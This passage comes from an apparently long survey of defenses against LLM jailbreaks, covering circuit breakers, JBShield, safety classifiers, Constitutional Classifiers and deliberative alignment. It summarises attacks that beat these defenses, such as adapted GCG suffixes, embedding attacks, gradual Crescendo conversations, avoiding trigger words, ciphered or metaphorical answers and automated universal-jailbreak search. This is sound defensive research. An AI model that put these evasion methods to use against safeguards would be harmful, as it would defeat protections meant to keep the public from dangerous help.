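$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{h(x_s)\cdot h'(x_s)}{\lVert h(x_s)\rVert\,\lVert h'(x_s)\rVert}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r)\rVert_2$$

4. Combine the losses and update the trained copy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

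The fraction in the rerouting loss is the cosine similarity between the old and new states. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose activations had only two dimensions and the frozen copy's state on a harmful text were $(3, 4)$. A new state of $(4, 3)$ has a cosine of $24/25 = 0.96$, so the loss is still high. At $(4, -3)$ the two states are at right angles and the loss is zero. The opposite state, $(-3, -4)$, has a cosine of $-1$, but ReLU keeps the loss at zero, so the loss doesn't push the new state past a right angle.

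The retain loss measures distance instead of angle, so harmless states have to keep both their direction and their size. If a state moved from $(3, 4)$ to $(6, 8)$, the cosine between the two would be 1 because the direction is the same, but the retain loss would be 5.

At the start, the copies are identical, so the cosine is 1 and the retain loss is zero. The schedule starts with all the weight on rerouting and gradually shifts weight to retaining until the two are equal. For Llama 3, with $\alpha = 10$, the weights on rerouting and retaining go from 10 and 0 to 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and to 5 and 5 at the end. Training took 150 steps and 20 minutes on one A100 processor, far less than R2D2 needed.

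The finished model's changed weights redirect harmful internal states so that they no longer lead to a useful answer, without a separate detector. The output often degenerates into repeated words and symbols. In one test, Zou and colleagues supplied the opening of a harmful answer. The trained model's states diverged sharply from the original model's while it was still reading that opening.

### Results on single prompts

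The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench requests before and after RR, with the relative reduction in parentheses. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. The TAP prompts were transferred, so the attack did not adapt them to the model under test.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% → 11.2% (87%) | 44.5% → 2.5% (94%) |
| PAIR | 69.5% → 23.3% (66%) | 18.7% → 7.5% (60%) |
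| TAP, transferred | 85.8% → 17.5% (80%) | 17.4% → 2.1% (88%) |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% → 0.0% (100%) | 3.7% → 0.0% (100%) |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 77.4% → 6.8% (91%) | 8.3% → 0.0% (100%) |
| Prefilling | 95.0% → 4.9% (95%) | 84.9% → 3.3% (96%) |
| Direct request | 57.8% → 4.9% (92%) | 12.4% → 1.2% (90%) |

RR's protection was unusually broad for a 2024 defense. R2D2 did slightly better against GCG in the same tests (7.8%), but PAIR still succeeded against it 59.9% of the time and TAP 68.7%. RR cut the success rates of PAIR and TAP by well over half without training on either. PAIR, which adapts its rewrites to the target, was the hardest attack for RR to stop on both models.

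For GCG, PAIR and TAP, the Llama 3 results are better evidence than the Mistral ones, because the original Llama 3 already refused most plain requests. AutoDAN and the handwritten jailbreaks succeeded less often than plain requests on the original Llama 3, so stopping them is weak evidence that the defense works. The prefilling results support the mechanism most clearly, because this attack skips the point where a model would normally refuse.

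The tests included no PAP prompts, so they provide little evidence about whether the method stops persuasive attacks. Zou and colleagues didn't train on any attacks, but they chose the method's settings using fixed attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set.

RR reduced capabilities only slightly. Scores on a test of conversational ability fell from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama 3, and average scores on six knowledge and reasoning tests fell by at most half a point. Refusals of harmless requests rose more noticeably. Of 500 harmless requests from real users, Llama 3 refused 2.2% before RR and 6.2% after, and Mistral refused 2.0% before and 3.4% after. R2D2 refused 10.6%.

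When Zou and colleagues trained a separate model on harmful answers from each of six categories, each model was most robust in categories close to its own. Training on a narrow category such as cybercrime generalized less well than training on a broad one such as illegal activities. So the method still requires varied harmful answers, though it reduces the need to collect varied attacks.

### The embedding attack

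The original tests also included an attack that adds vectors to the prompt's embeddings and optimizes them with GCG's objective, but without the restriction to real tokens. RR seemed to resist it well, with the attack succeeding 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted these low success rates because unrestricted attacks of this kind normally succeed every time. They changed how the search updated the vectors and started it from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of identical letters, which raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. They then sampled 20 answers per request during the search and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful, which brought both rates to 100%.

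The defense therefore looked strong in the first evaluation because the search for attacks was weak. But the result doesn't show that circuit breakers are worse than other defenses, since the same attack also succeeded on every request to Llama 2, Vicuna and an ordinary Mistral model.

Users of a hosted model can send only text. Schwinn and Geisler agree that this makes embedding attacks unrealistic there, and that the attacks matter mainly for models whose weights are public. They recommend the attack as a sanity check on claims of high robustness. The text-only restriction doesn't protect open-weight models, which include both models in these tests, and it doesn't prevent failures that ordinary chat messages can cause.

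### Human testers and gradual conversations

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations. Li and colleagues had human testers attack the RR version of Llama 3 through a chat interface. The testers obtained harmful answers to 51.7% of 240 HarmBench requests, and a successful attack took them about 14 minutes on average. Six automated attacks combined succeeded on 8.3%, with GCG at 2.9% and PAIR at 5.4%.

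The testers also attacked Cygnet, a more heavily protected Llama 3 model that combines circuit breakers with other controls on its activations. In the original tests, no text attack had ever worked on it. The testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, even though Li and colleagues counted only jailbreaks that happened before a circuit breaker ended the conversation. (The system instructions may have differed between the two evaluations.)

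These figures show that people could often get past circuit breakers, but they don't show how much protection the breakers gave, because the testers did not attack an undefended Llama 3. The testers succeeded less often against RR than against the other three defenses. They got past the model trained with latent adversarial training on 75.4% of requests, though it had looked about as strong as RR against automated attacks.

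Several testers reported that the RR model broke into gibberish at particular words and that they got further by avoiding them. If they were right, the breakers had partly learned to react to specific words. One gibberish reply usually spoiled the rest of the conversation, so testers had to start again. This would also annoy a harmless user who triggered it.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, by researchers at Microsoft, compares RR with an undefended model, which the human tests did not do. The researchers ran automated Crescendo conversations toward ten harmful goals, with up to ten turns and ten chances to back up and try again. Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original Llama 3 and 54.2% on the RR version, a relative reduction of 16%. In the original single-turn tests, RR had cut the average success rate from 38.1% to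 3.8%, a reduction of 90%.

The effect also varied greatly by goal. Success fell from 55.6% to 7.1% on one goal and rose from 52.9% to 62.5% on another. The plan was 20 trials per goal, but 7.1% isn't a possible result from 20 trials, so some must have dropped out. With so few trials, a ten-point difference on a single goal means little.

Circuit breakers did much better in a later test. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks, using HarmBench requests, against the same two versions of Llama 3. RR lowered Crescendo's success rate from 61.0% to 18.9%, a 69% reduction. The average success rate across all five attacks fell from 45.6% to 17.0%, a 63% reduction, and the reductions for individual attacks ranged from 38% to 75%.

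Crescendo's success rates without the defense are almost the same in the two studies, so a stronger attack on the original model can't explain the gap between 54.2% and 18.9%. The requests differed, and the judges and attack settings probably did too, so the Microsoft figure alone is weak evidence that circuit breakers do almost nothing against gradual conversations. They seem to give real protection there, but much less reliably than against single prompts, and it seems a skilled person can often get around it.

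### Why gradual conversations get through

The Microsoft researchers also looked at what happens inside the RR model when Crescendo works. They ran five successful conversations by hand and studied the activations for the final, harmful answer. For comparison, they trained probes to distinguish the circuit breaker set from the retain set using the activations of single tokens. The probes were more than 99% accurate on held-out single-turn examples.

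They then kept the wording of the final answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The probes classified many more of the answer's tokens as harmful when it followed a plain harmful request than when it followed the Crescendo conversation. The share classified as harmful also tended to fall as the model saw more of the conversation. In most cases, the largest drop came when one earlier exchange was added to the last one.

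Each token's state depends on the text before it, so identical harmful words can have different states after different conversations. This undercuts the assumption behind circuit breakers, that harmful output can be stopped through its internal states regardless of the prompt. Representation rerouting (RR) moves the states that occur in its training examples, so it may not stop a conversation that leads to the same answer through other states. The retain loss could make this worse, because it trains the model to keep the states of ordinary conversations unchanged, and a Crescendo conversation resembles an ordinary one until near the end.

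The back-and-forth format seems to matter little. When the researchers pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, the probes gave nearly identical results and the attack generally still worked. Hiding the model's earlier replies sometimes made the final answer look more harmful, but at other times had little effect. The researchers suggest that because each prompt lacks explicit harmful context, the model stays in a region it treats as benign, and by the last turn it has everything it needs to give a harmful answer.

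The explanation is plausible but rests on only five conversations, all chosen because they had beaten the defense. The probes were trained on single-turn examples, so they may be responding to some other difference between those examples and long conversations. The study did not test whether pushing the activations back toward the harmful region would trigger the circuit breaker, which would be stronger evidence of cause.

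A persuasive paragraph might get through in the same way, since it also puts a harmful answer in a respectable context. PAIR's relatively high success against RR is consistent with this, but the analysis covered only Crescendo.

### Successors and adaptive prompts

Later methods try to make the circuit breaker respond to more internal states or change what happens when it fails. Two variants from 2025, Representation Bending and X-Boundary, modify RR's losses, and X-Boundary is aimed at multi-turn jailbreaks. D-Judge rewords the model's replies, without changing the model, so that they keep their meaning but mislead the automated judge that guides an attack. Combined with RR, it lowered the average success rate of the five multi-turn attacks to 3.0%. Human attackers can judge the replies themselves, so this result is probably weak evidence about how well the defense works against them.

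In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested their own circuit-breaker models against an attacker that learns, through reinforcement learning, to rewrite prompts for one particular target. The attacker can draw on a collection of known jailbreaks and may also supply the opening of the answer. The table shows its success rates according to HarmBench's standard classifier and a second judge that checks whether an answer would be of practical use to someone who wanted to do harm.

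| Model | Judge | No defense | Circuit breakers | Circuit breakers with honeypots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | HarmBench | 83.9% | 38.1% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Practical use | 66.3% | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | HarmBench | 72.2% | 65.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Practical use | 60.0% | 44.4% | 8.3% |

Under the HarmBench judge, circuit breakers reduced the attack's success by 55% on Llama 3 but by only 9% on Qwen 3, a 2025 model. These are text attacks, so the reply about embedding access doesn't apply, although a host could block the part of the attack that supplies the opening of the answer. Under the stricter judge, the reductions were larger, at 81% and 26%. One likely reason is that when a circuit breaker activates, the answer can begin by complying and then become useless. A third judge, WildGuard, labeled 98% of the attacks on the defended Llama 3 successful, so the result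 depends heavily on how a jailbreak is defined.

The last column adds *honeypots*, answers that look harmful to simple judges but contain no usable instructions. Simko and colleagues train the model to avoid both honeypots and truly harmful answers, but to prefer a honeypot if it has to produce one or the other. On Qwen 3, this cut the rate of practically useful answers from 44.4% to 8.3%. On Llama 3, it made the defense worse, perhaps because the researchers chose the settings using embedding attacks and did not adjust them for the text attacker.

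*NeuroArmor* (2026) intervenes only while the model is running. It compares a prompt's internal representation with those of safer variants of the same prompt and steers the model toward them if the difference is large. According to the paper, the method reduces successful attacks but has trouble with harmless requests that sound borderline, and claims about real deployment would need broader tests.

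### JBShield and its re-evaluation

*JBShield* (2025) also reads a model's activations and changes them when it finds an attack. It looks for two directions. A "toxic" direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a "jailbreak" direction separates prompts that use a particular attack from the plain harmful requests behind them. A prompt $p$ gets a score for each, $s_t$ and $s_j$, and the detector flags it only if both reach their thresholds:

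$$s_t(p) \ge T_t \quad\text{and}\quad s_j(p) \ge T_j$$

Requiring both scores is a sensible way to leave plain harmful requests to the model's own refusal. A second component then strengthens the toxic signal, so that the model responds to the harm, and weakens the jailbreak signal. The original evaluation included attacks adapted to the defense and reported exceptional robustness, with no successes for the GCG-based attack on Llama 3 8B.

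But an attacker only has to lower one of the two scores. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, May 2026) re-evaluated the defense by changing GCG's objective to weaken refusal and lower the toxic score at the same time. It assumed an attacker who knows the model's weights and every detail of the defense. In the main setting, the search produced suffixes for 88 of 100 requests, and 47 of those suffixes (53.4%) both escaped the detector and obtained a harmful answer. The rate reached 64.1% when the detector was recalibrated with a different number of examples, and it was 30.7% in the main setting with the second component active. The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every suffix, so the suffixes that escaped did so by lowering the toxic score.

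Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives a list of 15 numbers. From examples of harmless and plainly harmful prompts, it learns what such lists normally look like. If $d_{+}(x)$ and $d_{-}(x)$ are the distances from prompt $x$ to the harmless and harmful groups, adjusted for the normal spread within each group, the score is

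$$M(x) = \min\big(d_{+}(x),\, d_{-}(x)\big)$$

A high score means the prompt resembles neither group. The threshold was set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. The table shows the share of attack prompts that each detector caught on Llama 3 8B. Each attack had 50 prompts, except the adapted GCG, which had 164.

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| GCG adapted to JBShield | About 0% | 100% |
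| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |

JBShield needs 30 examples of each type of attack for calibration and assumes that the defender knows which type a prompt belongs to, so its high figures for AutoDAN and PAIR are not evidence that a defense against gibberish carries over to fluent prompts. RTV's calibration uses no attacks, so its figures are a better test of whether one detector covers both kinds. RTV caught gibberish more often than fluent prompts, and Derya and Sunar attribute its weak result on PAIR to the fact that PAIR's prompts produce activations close to those of harmless prompts.

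A version of GCG adapted to evade RTV succeeded on only 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. Weakening refusal pulls the 15 numbers away from the harmless pattern, which makes it harder to evade RTV at the same time. The evaluation didn't include a fluent attack adapted in the same way, but RTV missed 42% of the PAIR prompts even though they weren't designed to evade it.

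## Classifiers that read prompts, answers or activations

RTV looks for attacks in a model's activations. It is one kind of *safety classifier*, a separate model or probe that reads the prompt, the answer or the activations and blocks harmful exchanges. A developer can add a classifier without retraining the chat model. How well its protection against gibberish prompts extends to fluent persuasive attacks depends heavily on which of the three it reads.

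### What each position can see

A prompt classifier runs before the chat model answers. Llama Guard, a language model that Meta fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe, is often used this way. The classifier has to detect the harmful request in the prompt, which should be easier when the request is followed by a GCG suffix than when it is rewritten persuasively.

An answer classifier checks what the model writes. Llama Guard can also do this by reading the prompt and the answer together. Gibberish and persuasive attacks both succeed only if the model gives a harmful answer, so an answer classifier's accuracy should depend less on the style of the attack than a prompt classifier's.

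A probe reads activations that the chat model computes anyway, so it needs almost no extra computation. It can classify the prompt before the answer begins or score the answer token by token. Kirch and colleagues' probes, which read only the last token of the prompt, often failed on attack methods that were not in their training data.

An attack's style can still affect whether an answer classifier catches it. An attacker can ask the model to reply in a cipher or to use innocent names for dangerous things, so that the answer looks harmless on its own. The attacker can also spread the harm over several turns, so that no single answer contains much of it. Both methods suit fluent attacks better than GCG, whose objective rewards a plain, affirmative answer.

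Attackers can also target the classifier itself. Kumar and colleagues used GCG suffixes to reduce one prompt filter's detection rate to zero when the filter had no other protection. An answer classifier is probably harder to fool this way, because the attacker has to get the chat model to write the misleading text.

### The cost of waiting for an answer

Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, compared running Llama Guard 2 before and after the chat model answers. Given only the prompt, it caught 71.6% of the AutoDAN prompts written for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and it took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds to reject an attack. When it ran after the full answer, a rejection took up to 8.8 seconds with one chat model and more than 334 seconds with another.

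One compromise uses a tiny model with about 125 million parameters to write 20 draft answers to each prompt. Llama Guard checks the drafts, and the system blocks the prompt if more than 15% are flagged as unsafe. The drafts can be poor, since no user sees them. The method works because jailbreaks written for a large model often affect small models too, while harmless prompts almost never lead a small model to write something unsafe.

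With the draft answers, Llama Guard missed an average of 57% fewer gibberish GCG attacks than when it read only the prompt, but only 8% fewer of AutoDAN's readable role-play attacks. The tiny model that writes the drafts may not follow a long scenario well enough to produce the harmful answer that would reveal the attack. Both versions accepted 98% of harmless prompts, and a rejection took at most 1.4 seconds.

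### The Security Cube benchmark

The systematic review by Xu and colleagues, published in May 2026, includes a benchmark called the Security Cube. It evaluates attacks, defenses and automated judges on several measures each, including cost and the effect on ordinary tasks. The main measure for defenses is the relative reduction in attack success, which is the same ratio used to measure carry-over.

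Xu and colleagues tested five defenses, one at a time, against 13 attacks, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. The protected models were Mistral 7B (2023) and Llama 3 8B (2024). One defense, Hidden State Guard, runs the prompt through a separate 7-billion-parameter model and classifies that model's internal activations before the chat model answers. The table shows relative reductions for five of the attacks, with Mistral's figure first and Llama 3's second.

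| Attack | Form of the prompt | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Handwritten template and optimized suffix | 99.4% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 89.9% / 89.7% |
| GPTFuzzer | Variants of handwritten templates | 98.3% / 95.7% | 98.8% / 100% | 97.0% / 87.0% |
| PAP | Persuasive rewrite | 33.4% / 35.9% | 100% / 100% | 67.6% / 96.2% |
| PAIR | Rewritten by a model | 24.5% / 0% | 96.2% / 97.3% | 46.5% / 76.4% |
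| ActorBreaker | Multi-turn conversation | 21.2% / 51.6% | 31.8% / 45.5% | 62.9% / 24.3% |

The benchmark didn't include plain GCG. LLM-Adaptive is the closest substitute, but much of its prompt is readable, so the table can't show how these defenses handle pure gibberish.

Llama Guard stopped nearly all LLM-Adaptive and GPTFuzzer attacks but at most about a third of PAP attacks. GPTFuzzer's templates are ordinary prose, so readability doesn't explain the difference. LLM-Adaptive and GPTFuzzer both leave the harmful request in plain words, while PAP and PAIR reword it. R2D2's results showed a similar pattern. However, Llama Guard stopped more than 90% of the otherwise successful attempts from two attacks that disguise the request, one by reversing text and the other by hiding the request in program code. Such odd formats may look suspicious in themselves.

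Llama Guard did not reduce PAIR's success rate on Llama 3, which is surprising because PAIR had succeeded on 37% of requests to that model without a defense. PAIR adapts its prompts to each target, so it may have found wording that Llama Guard accepts. Llama Guard also did not reduce the success rate on Llama 3 of AutoDAN-Turbo, another attack in which a language model writes the prompts, but it reduced that attack's success rate on Mistral by 31%.

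Hidden State Guard stopped nearly all PAP and PAIR attacks, by far the best result against persuasion in this comparison. But it stopped fewer than half of the ActorBreaker conversations and did badly against an attack that translates requests into other languages (20% and 49%). To support the persuasion results, the guard needs a test on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, such as role-play for a novel. Xu and colleagues checked usefulness on mathematics, logic and question answering, and a guard that blocked every elaborate scenario would pass that check.

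Across the five attacks in the table, circuit breakers protected Mistral more evenly than either guard. Their lowest reduction in successful attacks was 46.5%, compared with 21.2% for Llama Guard and 31.8% for Hidden State Guard. Across all 13 attacks, though, the three defenses' lowest reductions on Mistral were about the same. Circuit breakers stopped only 23% of the successful attacks by DrAttack, which splits a request into parts. On Llama 3, they stopped only 24.3% of ActorBreaker's.

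Llama Guard and Hidden State Guard both worked as prompt filters in this benchmark, so it provides little evidence about answer classifiers. Aligner, a model that rewrites finished answers, was the only defense that acted on them. On Mistral, it removed 97.8% of LLM-Adaptive's successes but only 1.7% of PAP's and 11.9% of PAIR's. The effectiveness of a defense that acts on answers can therefore still depend heavily on the style of the attack. Aligner reads the prompt as well as the answer, so a persuasive prompt may influence it too. It also added about 30 seconds, compared with 3.2 for Hidden State Guard and 0.8 for Llama Guard.

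### Eight defenses at once

Combining several classifiers might cover the gaps that each one leaves. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses separately and together, using 160 forbidden questions and nine models, the newest being DeepSeek-V3 from late 2024. It is the conference version of their 2024 comparison of attacks. The defenses included Prompt Guard, a small Meta classifier that screens prompts for jailbreak attempts, and three generations of Llama Guard. The table shows average attack success rates.

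| Attack | No added defense | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | 87% | 87% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 70% | 70% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| GCG | 57% | 9% | 12% | 17% | 2% |
| PAIR | 64% | 64% | 56% | 33% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 65% | 59% | 38% | 19% |

LAA, which the Security Cube calls LLM-Adaptive, was the most successful of the 17 attacks on undefended models, but Prompt Guard stopped it completely. Like AutoDAN, it starts from a handwritten jailbreak, and Chu and colleagues attribute both results to the similarity of such prompts.

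Prompt Guard reduced GCG's success by 79%, but PAIR's by only 12.5% and TAP's by 9%. Llama Guard 3's reductions were more even, at 70%, 48% and 42%. All eight defenses together reduced GCG's success by 96%, PAIR's by 75% and TAP's by 71%. Together they protected substantially against fluent rewrites, but PAIR and TAP still succeeded about eight or nine times as often as GCG.

The 160 questions make the classifiers look somewhat weaker than they are. Without any attack, the models answered 42% of them on average, and they answered most questions in some categories, such as political campaigning and failing to disclose the use of AI. A classifier trained to detect serious harm is unlikely to block such questions. This can't fully explain the gap between GCG and PAIR, because both attacks used the same questions, although GCG's average covers only the five open-weight models it could run on.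 More seriously, the study didn't measure how many harmless prompts the eight defenses blocked together.

### How Constitutional Classifiers learn

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built for a narrower purpose. It protects against *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An untrained person would need help with many steps to build such a weapon, so a trick that works only once is less dangerous than one that works reliably.

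The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that describes forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. The rules guide the production of training data:

1. A model without safety training writes requests for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase this text and wrap it in known jailbreaks, often several at a time.
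3. A language model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new attacks, including long and multi-turn ones.
4. Anthropic fine-tunes one classifier on prompts and another on answers, adding ordinary harmless text to limit false alarms.

The prompt classifier also learns to block requests that set up a code for the answer, since the answer classifier might not be able to decode the answer.

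The answer classifier gives a score at every token, so the system can stop an answer partway through. Let $t_{1:T}$ be an answer of $T$ tokens, and let $y$ be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and it preserves the classifier's general grasp of language. The second term trains the classifier to predict the correct verdict on the whole answer after each token $T'$, using only the text so far. This term is therefore lower when the classifier recognizes early where an answer is heading.

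During training, the prediction gradually changes from the score at the current token to the highest score so far. If the scores at three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the highest scores so far are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. Using the highest score matches how the system works in use, because a stopped answer doesn't resume when the score falls.

Sharma and colleagues say that filtering answers mitigates GCG along with many other common attacks. The method isn't specific to suffixes. They chose classifiers partly because they had tried fine-tuning a model on successful attacks, and the protection didn't reliably extend to new settings, such as from text to code.

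### Testing the first system

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to obtain answers to ten questions with one strategy. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They tried role-play, gradual conversations, ciphers and ways of splitting a task into innocent parts.

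None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. Nine reports contained more than six such answers. When answers had to match the unprotected model's full detail, no report contained more than five. One report at first seemed to succeed on every question, but a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier raised an alarm.

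In the most successful reports, testers either reworded dangerous questions to sound harmless or asked for very long answers, which gained points from the automated grader through sheer volume. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. None of the successes used well-known jailbreaks that state the harmful aim openly, so the attacks that got through were mostly fluent rewordings.

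A later comparison measured the two classifiers' effects on a sample of the testers' prompts. With only Claude's ordinary safety training, the attack success rate was about 14%. Adding the prompt classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without classifiers, probably because testers had changed the questions so much to get past the system.

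The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for real use. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper and more selective version that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests with attack techniques left out of training, the protected model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

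That means attack success fell from 86% to 5%, a relative reduction of about 94%. The figure is an average over a test set that combined ciphers, translations, rewordings and published jailbreaks. The protection therefore extended to unfamiliar attacks as a group, but we can't tell from the average whether it was equal for gibberish and persuasion.

### Reading the answer in context

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and had the model put them back together. Others had the model write its answer in metaphors or substitute names that made sense only with the prompt, which the answer classifier did not read.

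Such disguises also make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but 32% and 49% under two attacks that combined both tactics. The gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

The new system replaces the prompt classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the prompt and then monitors the answer in the context of the prompt. In the tests, it ran without a separate answer classifier. It was effective but used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, so Cunningham and colleagues added a smaller classifier that reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger one. Many false alarms from the smaller classifier are acceptable because each leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

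The final version uses a probe for the first stage. At each token $t$, the probe takes the chat model's activations from all layers, joined into one vector $\psi_t$, and computes a score with learned weights $W$ and $b$. Training averages the scores over the last $M = 16$ tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(W^{\top}\psi_{t-k} + b\right), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

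The weight $w_t$ determines how much token $t$ counts in the training loss, and $\tau$, set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. A token with an average score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. A harmful answer often begins harmlessly, and this weighting lets the probe score the beginning as harmless without a penalty. But a confident false alarm in a harmless answer adds a lot to the loss.

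On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose work was not in the training data, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probe also did much better than Kirch and colleagues' probes on new attacks, probably largely because it had far more varied training data and could read the answer as well as the prompt. The testers whose work was in the training data may have used similar techniques, so the test was less strict than leaving out a whole attack method.

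The probe and the external classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two external classifiers. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The table compares the four designs. A "high-risk" attack is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

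| Design | Compute, relative to the first | Testers' queries | High-risk attacks found | User queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

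The compute savings are very large, and the refusal rates are low enough for everyday use. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the first design's rate, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions, payments and protected models also changed between rounds. Still, in about 1,700 hours of testing, no one found a strategy that got past the final design and produced answers to all eight questions at half detail.

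### Later failures

Testers later got past the first generation of classifiers. Four of the 13 high-risk attacks on separate prompt and answer classifiers got the model to answer all eight questions, and they took testers an average of 27 hours to develop. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* also reports that a bug bounty on the earlier system produced one universal jailbreak.

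Testers in the paid program found no universal jailbreak for the version with a small and a large exchange classifier. But Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the program found one, using automated tools and a lot of effort. So when one group of testers finds no universal jailbreak, people with more skill or better tools might still find one.

In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute announced a fully automated method for developing universal jailbreaks. The institute believes this was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The method needs to know only whether the system blocked an input, so an attacker can optimize against a classifier without access to its weights or scores. Limiting repeated blocked attempts from one user might make this harder, though the classifier can't impose that limit by itself.

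### Protecting a few dangerous subjects

Constitutional Classifiers seem to protect more evenly across attack styles than Llama Guard does in the two benchmarks, probably in large part because their scope is narrow. Llama Guard has to detect many kinds of harm in one pass, while a classifier for chemical weapons can be trained entirely on one subject in many languages and disguises. Sharma and colleagues found that adding more kinds of disguise to the training data generally improved detection.

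A classifier with a narrow scope can also be strict without refusing many harmless requests, because few users ask about anything close to the forbidden subject. With similar methods, the classifiers for chemical weapons alone raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, while classifiers for all four kinds of weapon had a false alarm rate of about 1.74%. The increase in refusals from the chemical weapons classifiers was more noticeable for people asking ordinary chemistry questions.

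But a classifier that works across attack styles still covers only the subjects it was trained on. If a persuasive prompt or an optimized suffix asks for help with fraud or malicious software, a classifier trained only on weapons isn't trained to block the answer, so stopping the attack depends on the chat model's refusal training. The 95% block rate therefore can't be compared directly with results on HarmBench, which covers a much wider range of harms.

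A narrow scope may also give fluent attacks an advantage near the boundary of the forbidden field. A GCG suffix leaves the subject of the request unchanged, so the answer still falls clearly within that field. A fluent rewrite can move the question toward a neighboring subject that the rules permit and ask for a technique with both harmless and dangerous uses. The classifier then has to distinguish legitimate answers that would help someone build a weapon from those that wouldn't. A stricter threshold would catch more of these cases, but it would also block more chemists and biologists who ask the same questions for ordinary reasons.

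## Models trained to reason about safety before answering

A classifier has to infer the purpose of a question that falls near the boundary of a forbidden subject. Some developers train the chat model itself to do this. A *reasoning model* writes intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers, and it can use them to compare a request with written safety rules. Gibberish and persuasive jailbreaks both have to preserve enough of the harmful request to get a useful answer, so a model that identifies the underlying request might resist both.

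### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method of this kind for o1 and the company's other reasoning models. Earlier safety training also started from written rules, but developers used the rules only to label or score example answers, and the model had to infer the rules from the results. In deliberative alignment, the model learns the text of the rules. Training has four stages:

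1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. A reasoning model receives safety-related prompts together with the rules for each category. It writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, then an answer. A second model, which can also see the rules, scores the results, and OpenAI filters out the poor ones.
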